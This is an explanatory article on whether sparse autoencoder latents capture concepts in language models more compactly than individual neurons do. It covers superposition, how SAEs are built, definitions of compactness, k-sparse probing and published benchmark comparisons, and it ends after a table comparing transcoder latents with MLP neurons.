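# Do sparse autoencoder features capture concepts more compactly than neurons?

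## Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Individual neurons in the larger network are hard to interpret because each often reacts to several unrelated things. Advocates of SAEs hold that one dictionary entry will often represent a concept, such as toxic text or a plural subject, that would otherwise take many neurons to detect. Researchers disagree about how often that is true, and partly about whether "compact" should mean, for example, using fewer units to detect a concept or fewer to change it.

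The dispute matters because anyone trying to understand a network must first choose which parts to study. If one number inside a chatbot tracks toxicity, an engineer can log it while the model runs and lower it to see whether the replies change. If the same information is spread across four hundred neurons that each do other work, logging it takes a separate classifier, and lowering it disturbs that other work. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, their study of a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic, count monitoring and predictable intervention among the things a good set of parts would allow. Their more basic reason for wanting such a set is that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, so nobody can search all of it, and people have to divide it into pieces they can understand separately.

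### Three places to look for a neuron

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one. This vector, the residual stream, passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. The layer's attention block brings in information from other tokens. Its feed-forward block, or MLP, adds the result of a computation on the one token alone. Leaving normalisation aside, the MLP works in three steps:

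1. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, the up-projection, to get a longer vector.
2. It applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the longer vector separately. ReLU, the simplest such function, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (Many recent models also multiply in a second up-projection here, again entry by entry.)
3. It multiplies the result by another matrix, the down-projection, which brings it back to d numbers, and adds these to the residual stream.

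The entries of step 2's output are MLP neurons. The d entries of the down-projection's output are MLP-output coordinates, and the d entries of the running total are residual-stream coordinates. Researchers have called all three "neurons". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on tracing a model's computations used MLP outputs as the "neurons" to compare with SAEs. They also test the MLP neurons proper.

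The choice matters because the axes are not all equivalent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a basis (a set of coordinate axes) *privileged* when something in the architecture makes its axes special, and typically reserves the word "neuron" for axes of that kind. An elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU is enough to make a basis privileged. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the axes of the MLP neurons changes what the network computes. This somewhat encourages useful properties to line up with those axes during training, but does not guarantee that they will.

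The residual stream has no such step. Every block reads from it and writes to it through matrices. Rotating the whole stream and folding the matching rotation into each of those matrices would give a network with completely different coordinates but identical outputs. There is therefore no more reason to expect coordinate 17 to be meaningful than any other direction in the space. The same argument applies to MLP-output coordinates, which come after the down-projection and lie in the same space.

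In trained models, the axes of the residual stream are not completely arbitrary. In large models, a few residual-stream coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. After they removed a small dependence on the axes from the model's normalisation, rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the models performed as well as usual and the outliers in the stream disappeared. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately and so treats the stored axes as special. A later post, *adam optimizer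 causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. Still, a few oversized coordinates fall far short of one coordinate per concept, and the rotation argument leaves little reason to look for concepts on the residual axes.

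### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but they are often still uninterpretable. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*, and one that responds to a single concept is called *monosemantic*.

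The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature here is something the network itself represents, whereas a concept is a category that people define and label in data, so the two may not coincide. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature and tentatively settled on a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

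Geometry makes the superposition hypothesis plausible. A space can hold only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with its dimensions. Nearly perpendicular directions can still overlap slightly, which causes interference. When one feature is active, every direction that overlaps with it appears slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features seldom occur together and interference stays low.

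Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such an arrangement. Their toy network compresses a vector x of features into a shorter vector h = Wx, then estimates the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, the i-th column of W. They trained the network with five features of unequal importance and a two-dimensional h. When features were present on nearly every input, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

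The ReLU allows the network to gain by storing more features than it has dimensions, which the same network without a ReLU never does. When feature i alone is active at strength 1, the output for another feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ). If the two directions point away from each other, the product is negative, and with a zero bias the ReLU removes it, so the overlap causes no error. These results come from very small networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real models.

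A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. In a glossary quoted in the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains that a network might have no more features than dimensions and still represent them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons, so that neurons respond to several features. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features.

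Bricken and colleagues also describe a model with one neuron that either fires or does not. Four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, even though the model has no superposition.

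SAEs specifically address superposition. If features are only at an angle to the neurons, a rotation is enough to recover them, and the dictionary doesn't need more entries than the space has dimensions. In the one-neuron case, no dictionary could separate A from B, because both produce exactly the same activation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation vector x is the sum of a few feature directions out of a great many, and the problem is to find both the directions and the amounts from examples of x alone. This is an old problem called dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximate method for it, in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

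z = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, a and b are vectors of biases, and training sets all four. Each entry of z is a *latent* (many papers say "SAE feature"). A latent has an activation, the number zᵢ, and a direction, Dᵢ, which is the i-th column of D. The second equation therefore rebuilds x as a constant plus z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ and so on. The *dictionary size* is the number of latents, normally much larger than the length of x. Training minimises

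‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

averaged over many activation vectors. The vector x − x̂ is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activity that the SAE fails to rebuild, and the first term is its squared length. The second term penalises activation, with λ setting the exchange rate between the two. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that without the penalty an SAE could rebuild its input without separating anything. It is easy to see how. With twice as many latents as coordinates, one latent could carry the positive part of each coordinate and another the negative part, a perfect copy that explains nothing.

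Researchers want a low *L0*, the average number of latents active on one token. But L0 is a count, which provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss above penalises the sum of the activations (their L1 norm) instead. An SAE could lower this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, which is why Bricken and colleagues hold every direction at length one. The penalty also makes activations too small. If one feature is present at strength 1, and a latent with exactly its direction has activation z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2.

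Later variants mostly change the function that follows the encoder's matrix. The ReLU SAE described above keeps every positive value and relies on the penalty for sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at k. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up this variant in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead*. It learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged.

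None of these removes the trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction that Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe. For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents typically means a worse reconstruction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Dictionary size can also overstate how many latents are used, since roughly 65% of the latents in the largest SAE did not activate once over a sample of ten million tokens.

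How much an SAE's reconstruction error matters depends on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues put an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, so that the later layers received x̂ in place of x. The model's predictions became about as good as those expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An older measure compares this drop in performance with the drop from setting the same activations to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison.

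Excellent sparsity and reconstruction scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found anything of interest. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents, one active at a time, could assign a latent to every possible vector and reconstruct each one perfectly while revealing no structure. Training also doesn't label the latents. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting texts that activate it and asking a language model what they have in common, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe in Google's explainer *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. The loss contains no term for human concepts, so any match between a latent and a concept has to be checked after training.

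### Three concepts in two dimensions

A case small enough to work by hand shows what an SAE can gain and lose. Three concepts lie in a plane at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). They form an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues give as the optimal way to fit three equally important and equally sparse features into two dimensions. The SAE has three latents whose directions match the concepts exactly. Its biases are zero, and it uses the same directions to encode and decode. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also uses this design, called "tied weights". Each latent's activation is the dot product of its direction with the input, or zero if that product is negative.

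| Concepts present | Activation vector | Latents | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only the second concept is present, both coordinates change. The first coordinate is −0.5 for both the second and third concepts, but the second coordinate has opposite signs for them, so a reader free to pick the coordinate and the cut-off could still tell them apart with one number. The latents make this easier. The dot product of any two different directions in the triangle is −1/2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so exactly one of the three latents is active.

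The result is worse when the first and second concepts occur together. Each of the two matching latents receives 1 from its own concept and −1/2 from the other, so the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). These are the right two latents, but at half strength, so they rebuild only half the vector and the rest becomes reconstruction error. The error comes from the encoder, which measures each direction separately in a single pass and cannot allow for the overlap. With the same dictionary, latents of (1, 1, 0) would rebuild the vector exactly. Doubling every latent would fix the result for the pair, but a concept occurring alone would then be rebuilt at twice its strength. A TopK encoder with k = 2 gives the same half-strength latents.

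A slower method that searched for the best combination would get the pair right. Bricken and colleagues decided against such methods, partly because they worried that these might be strong enough to recover features the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer and should have about the same power. On that view, the error in the table results partly from restricting the search to features the network could plausibly access.

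In the bottom row, the three directions cancel, so the SAE reconstructs the vector with no error but misses every concept. The cancellation had already removed the information before the vector reached the SAE.

How often this happens depends on how sparse the concepts are. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. If each occurs on half of inputs, the figure is 57%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, similarly suggests that rare features in networks generally are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. The example's coordinates go negative, which ReLU outputs never do, so it represents residual-stream or MLP-output coordinates and applies less to MLP neurons.

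### Which unit to use

Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues argue that latents are the better unit because they are more often monosemantic. *The Knowledge Microscope: Features as Better Analytical Lenses than Neurons* (2025) also favours latents. Arora and colleagues argue that well-chosen neurons do as well, because a circuit (a set of units that accounts for a given behaviour) can be as small when made of MLP neurons as when made of latents. Neither may be the network's natural unit, since neurons mix concepts and latents leave part of the activity unexplained. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

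## What it means to represent a concept compactly

Whether latents are more compact than neurons depends on what a researcher counts. There are at least four candidates:

1. The number of units needed to detect a concept. This is the smallest k for which some classifier that reads only k units (a k-sparse probe) reaches a chosen accuracy on labelled examples.
2. The number of units needed to account for a behaviour, or to change it. Accounting for a behaviour means finding the smallest circuit that preserves a chosen share of it when every other unit takes its average value. Changing it means finding the smallest set of units whose alteration moves the behaviour by a chosen amount.
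3. L0, the average number of units active on one token.
4. Description length, the number of bits needed to specify which units are meant and what values they take.

A dictionary can easily have a low L0 and still spread one concept over many latents, because L0 describes the whole dictionary rather than any particular concept. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of latents for the letter "P", each active in a different context. If only one of them is active on a given token, L0 stays low, but a detector for "P" still has to read them all. L0 is also awkward to compare with neurons, because many recent models use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so nearly every MLP neuron counts as active unless someone chooses a cut-off.

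The claim that latents are compact is about small k, because latents have no advantage in principle when k is unlimited. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they cannot contain information that the vector lacks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that information lost in reconstruction is one reason SAEs do worse than simple classifiers at detecting known concepts.

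### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a single unit detects a concept. *Precision* is the share of the inputs activating the unit that contain the concept. *Recall* is the share of the inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. If a collection includes 1,000 toxic texts and a latent activates on 100 texts, 90 of them toxic, its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.09. The two are commonly combined into F1, their harmonic mean 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. In this example, F1 is about 0.16.

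These numbers depend on what counts as active. For a ReLU latent, anything above zero is a natural choice, but a residual-stream coordinate is almost never zero, so we have to choose a cut-off. Precision also depends on how common the concept is. A unit that activates on 90% of toxic texts and 1% of other texts has a precision of 0.99 if half the texts are toxic, but 0.48 if only 1% are. AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, needs no cut-off and doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

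### When one unit can suffice

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a unit are also a set, so the problem is how well the two sets match. They define three levels of success:

- A unit *detects* a concept if it is active on all of it, which is a recall of 1. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word, since a unit that is always active detects every concept.
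- A unit *separates* a concept if it is also inactive on every other input in the data, which makes precision 1 as well.
- A unit *approximates* a concept to within ε if the two sets differ by at most ε over the whole activation space, including regions where the dataset has no examples. A unit that separates a concept perfectly in one dataset may still activate on unrelated inputs that the dataset did not include.

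A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so one latent can separate a concept from all other inputs only if a flat boundary fits between them. Zhang and colleagues state this condition using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes. One unit can separate the concept if and only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of the other inputs.

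The three concepts in the plane show both outcomes. Unless all three occur together, every vector that includes the first concept has a first coordinate of at least 0.5, and every other vector has one of at most 0, so a boundary at 0.25 separates them. But when all three are present, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is. The hulls then share that point, so no unit can separate the vectors that include the first concept from those that don't.

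A concept that lies between others is also difficult for a single latent to detect. If cold, warm and hot inputs lie in that order along a line, any latent that is active on "warm" is also active on "cold" or "hot". A detector can solve this by requiring two latents to be active together, one that excludes "cold" and one that excludes "hot". That strategy fails for "cold or hot", because the region where several ReLU latents are all active is convex, so if it contains "cold" and "hot" it also contains "warm". But a probe that adds up its units could use one latent for "cold" and another for "hot", so this limit applies only to detectors that require all their latents to be active at once.

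Zhang and colleagues tested such detectors by ranking latents by F1 and requiring the top N to be active together. For a synthetic concept surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven. They also tested ten classes of photograph and five levels of star rating for Yelp reviews. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of these 15 concepts scored best with several latents. When both ReLU and TopK SAEs were considered, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single TopK latent. Whether a TopK latent is active depends partly on how strongly the other latents respond, so its boundary need not be flat.

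None of these experiments included a model's own neurons, and the theorem gives no reason to expect latents to do better than neurons, because an MLP neuron with a ReLU also has a flat boundary in its input space. The theorem also establishes only whether a suitable unit could exist, not whether training would produce one. If latents do better in practice, it must be because a large dictionary contains more boundaries to choose from, or because training an SAE puts them in more useful places.

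### Units needed for a behaviour

It is possible to detect a concept without touching the model, but measuring a unit's part in a behaviour requires an intervention. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give a careful version for MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer and kept the top-scoring ones, in their main results the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the neurons that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then set the circuit to zero and computed

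necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

where the random set contains as many neurons as the circuit, drawn from outside it. If the intact model scores 80%, removing the circuit leaves 20% and removing the random set leaves 70%, then necessity is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The control matters because removing enough neurons of any kind will damage a model.

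A small circuit is not always a compact account of the behaviour. Li and Subramani found that, for a typical model and task, the shared circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons selected on any one example. Reporting only the shared circuit's size would therefore badly understate how many neurons were selected as important on each input.

The number of units that is enough to produce a behaviour may also differ from the number that must change to stop it. If two units carry the same information, keeping either one may be enough to produce the behaviour, but stopping it requires changing both. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly distinguishes removing information about a property, which tests whether the model needs it, from patching that information in from another input, which tests whether it is sufficient.

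### Counting bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify which units represent a concept. Unlike a count of units, it is larger for one unit out of a million than for one out of ten. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, and picking k items in no particular order takes log₂(N choose k) bits. The table applies these formulas to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 9,216 MLP neurons per layer.

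| Units to name | Chosen from | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MLP neuron | 9,216 | 13.2 |
| 1 latent | 65,536 | 16.0 |
| 1 latent | 1,048,576 | 20.0 |
| 5 MLP neurons | 9,216 | 58.9 |
| 4 latents | 65,536 | 59.4 |

Naming one latent takes far fewer bits than naming five neurons, but more than naming one neuron. If detecting a concept took either four latents or five neurons, using latents would require fewer units but slightly more bits. A larger dictionary makes every latent's name longer, though it may also reduce how many latents need to be named.

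The table leaves out the bits needed to specify a latent's direction. Neurons come with the model, whereas *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes latents as learned approximations of it. Someone who has the model but not the SAE therefore needs the latent's direction as well as its number. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, a direction has 2,304 entries, or about 18,000 bits at 8 bits each. For a single concept, that is far more than the difference between 16 bits and 59. It matters much less if the same dictionary describes many activations, because all 65,536 directions take about 1.2 billion bits, or roughly one bit per token over a billion tokens.

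### Choosing a dictionary size

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same reasoning to whole activation vectors. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the friend rebuilds the vector. Among SAEs whose error is below some tolerance ε, the minimum-description-length (MDL) principle prefers the one that needs the fewest bits. If the dictionary has D latents and each activation takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

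L0 × (B + log₂D)

For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits. The order of the latents doesn't matter, and a code that exploited this would save about 300 bits. Sending the original 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate latent for every possible input of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but identifying the active latent would take 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a total of 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. With either figure, the ordinary SAE has the shortest code of the three.

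This comparison is not evidence that latents are more compact than MLP neurons. The 768 numbers are residual-stream coordinates, and the sender transmits all of them rather than selecting the useful ones. The SAE also explains only 93% of the variance, and the calculation doesn't count the information needed to describe the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair for this reason.

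The formula is more useful for choosing between dictionaries. If the GPT-2 dictionary is doubled, it takes one more bit to identify each active latent, so at the same reconstruction error the larger dictionary saves bits only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62 or lower. A researcher who minimised L0 alone would keep enlarging the dictionary for any reduction. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead compared the description lengths of SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, at the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while the narrowest had latents that resembled small fragments. Description length was lowest at an intermediate size, where latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but the dataset is very simple, and the method requires training many SAEs to pick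 one.

Splitting a concept can also lower L0 while increasing the number of bits needed to describe which latents are active. Suppose that A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each, or three that are never active together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting them into three lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If A and B instead occur together on 9% of inputs, splitting still lowers L0, but it also shortens the description to about 0.60 bits, because one latent can now report the frequent case where both are present.

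Single SAE latents may be the wrong unit for representing a concept compactly, even at the best dictionary size. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped directions into blocks, each of which switches on or off as a whole, and trained these dictionaries on DINOv3, an image model. Their description length also includes the reconstruction error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions did best. This is partly because specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits. Picking four latents out of 65,536 takes 59 bits, but if the same latents form 16,384 blocks of four, picking one block takes 14. The results don't show whether the same holds for language models, and Fel and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions they found may reflect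 the visual and spatial nature of DINOv3's tasks.

### Compactness, clarity and causal importance

A short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call *independent additivity*, which means that a person should be able to understand each latent separately, and to understand several together by adding up the separate explanations. An SAE's decoder adds up one vector per active latent, which satisfies the additive part of the requirement but doesn't guarantee that a person can understand each vector.

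Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and, for each letter, took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. One latent per letter is as compact as detection can be, but only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The one for "b", for example, also activated on "getBean" and "listBox". The best description of it was roughly "the letter near the start", but a rule that scored 0.93 on held-out tokens had an F1 of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary. The latent is therefore a poor detector for an engineer who wants to find tokens starting with "b", though it may, as Zhang and colleagues would say, represent a concept of its own that human vocabulary doesn't name.

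Monosemanticity differs from compactness because it starts from the unit rather than the concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score for how coherent a latent's activating inputs are, which requires no concept labels. A coherent unit may still cover only a small part of a concept. In the image classifier InceptionV1, individual neurons and individual latents respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. Each has a clear meaning, but detecting curves in general takes many of them, whereas Fel and colleagues found a single block that covered every angle.

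A latent that is easy to explain can still have poor coverage. Researchers usually score an explanation by asking a language model to label texts for the described concept and checking whether the labels match the latent's activations. Tian and colleagues instead measured what they call sensitivity. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar ones, and recorded how many of the new texts activated the latent. Sensitivity resembles recall, except that the latent's own examples, rather than a labelled concept, define the target.

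They tested an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts written to imitate their real examples, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't seem to be the cause. Without knowing each text's source, human judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. Low sensitivity therefore affected only a small share of the latents tested. But the tests excluded rare latents and those that stopped responding when the text was shortened, so the rate across all latents could be different.

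Larger dictionaries make this problem worse. Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. But *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that wider SAEs have more monosemantic latents. The models and measures differ, but the two results are compatible because each latent may become more monosemantic and cover less as a dictionary grows.

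A unit can also accurately detect something the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed information about a grammatical property from a language model's activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing information about parts of speech or grammatical relations caused large drops in accuracy. Removing information about where phrases start and end improved accuracy by 0.21 and 0.32 percentage points, although a probe could read that information from the activations. The experiment removed directions found by probes, not single neurons or latents, but in principle a latent could mark the start of every phrase with perfect precision and recall and still play no part in predicting the next word.

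Two papers provide some direct evidence of this gap for latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output. They found that few latents score highly on both. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) argues that the latents active on a given input do not contribute equally to the output. The number of latents that affect the model's next word could therefore be much smaller than L0.

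## Detecting a concept with a few units

To find out how many units it takes to detect a concept, researchers train k-sparse probes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts, label each one for whether it contains the concept, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run the model on the texts and record every unit's activation. If the label applies to a whole text, average each unit's activations over the tokens, or read only the last token.
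3. Using the training texts alone, score each unit by how well it separates the two groups, and keep the best k. A common score is the absolute difference between a unit's mean activation on texts with the concept and its mean on texts without it.
4. Fit a classifier that reads only those k units, usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability.
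5. Measure the classifier on the test texts, repeat for other values of k, and plot the scores against k.

Doing this for both neurons and latents gives two curves to compare.

In step 3, researchers usually score units one at a time because a layer with 9,216 neurons contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ sets of five, far too many to try. But the five units that score best individually may not work best together. Suppose that two latents activate on French news and a third on French poetry. The two news latents may rank highest, even though pairing either one with the poetry latent would detect French better. The measured k is therefore only an upper bound on the number of units a concept needs.

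### Single neurons that detect a concept

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied this method to MLP neurons in seven models from Pythia, an open family of language models. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 concepts in ten categories, including human languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. They also compared several ways of choosing neurons, including one that, for small k, finds the provably best set from a shortlist of promising neurons.

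*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that a single neuron was enough to detect some concepts. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to broad properties of the text, such as whether it is Python code. In early layers, a probe had to combine several neurons to detect a compound word such as "social security", and each of those neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Probes needed fewer neurons per concept in larger models on average, but individual concepts varied. Some gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, others split into more specific concepts, and many did not change.

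A high score at k = 1 depends heavily on which texts without the concept are in the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well. If the non-politicians are replaced with random words, a neuron that responds to any person will also score well. Averaging over tokens causes a similar problem, because a neuron for French nouns and one for French verbs can each look like a neuron for French. For these reasons, they say that conclusive claims about monosemantic neurons are not yet possible. The same problems affect probes that use latents.

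### Latents and neurons on the same tasks

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran the best-known probing test of SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and tested them on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets:

- biographies, labelled by profession
- Amazon reviews, labelled by product category and sentiment
- European parliamentary texts, labelled by language
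- source code, labelled by programming language
- news articles, labelled by topic

Each task had 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The probes used one, two or five latents, chosen by the difference in mean activation.

All of the SAEs did significantly better than a baseline that read the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. But this baseline is weak, because there is little reason to expect residual-stream coordinates to line up with concepts. The other baseline used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The latents' lead over these grew substantially between k = 1 and k = 5. Karvonen and colleagues compared latents with MLP neurons only on how well a language model could describe what activates them. Their probing results therefore show that latents capture concepts more compactly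 than residual-stream coordinates, but don't test whether they do so more compactly than MLP neurons.

Lowering an SAE's L0 doesn't necessarily make its best single latent a better detector. At k = 1, the best SAEs were ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, which is denser than researchers usually choose.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE latents with MLP neurons on the same benchmark, using SAEs that reconstruct the output of the MLP block. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.827 and the latents of an SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.846. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons scored 0.876 and the latents of an SAE with 32,000 latents scored 0.879. The latents scored slightly higher even though the SAEs explained only 70% and 59% of the variance of the activations, respectively.

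These gaps are small, but so are the trained models' margins over the same models with random weights. With random weights, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.798, presumably because its activations still carry information about which words are in the text. In the trained model, neurons scored 0.029 higher than that and latents 0.048 higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, the margins were 0.039 for neurons and 0.042 for latents. The neurons' scores also depended on weak activations. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero, the score on Gemma-2-2B fell to 0.768.

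The most direct comparison at several values of k uses transcoders rather than SAEs. A transcoder also has a large dictionary of sparse latents, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs one set of activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested nine model-transcoder pairs on 113 tasks. It treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and ranked all units by the difference in means. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the nine pairs, including those with the neurons' smallest (Gemma 3 4B) and largest (Gemma 2 2B) leads at k = 1.

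| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Latents, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 4 | Latents, k = 4 | Neurons, k = 16 | Latents, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.888 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.902 | 0.877 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.897 | 0.854 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

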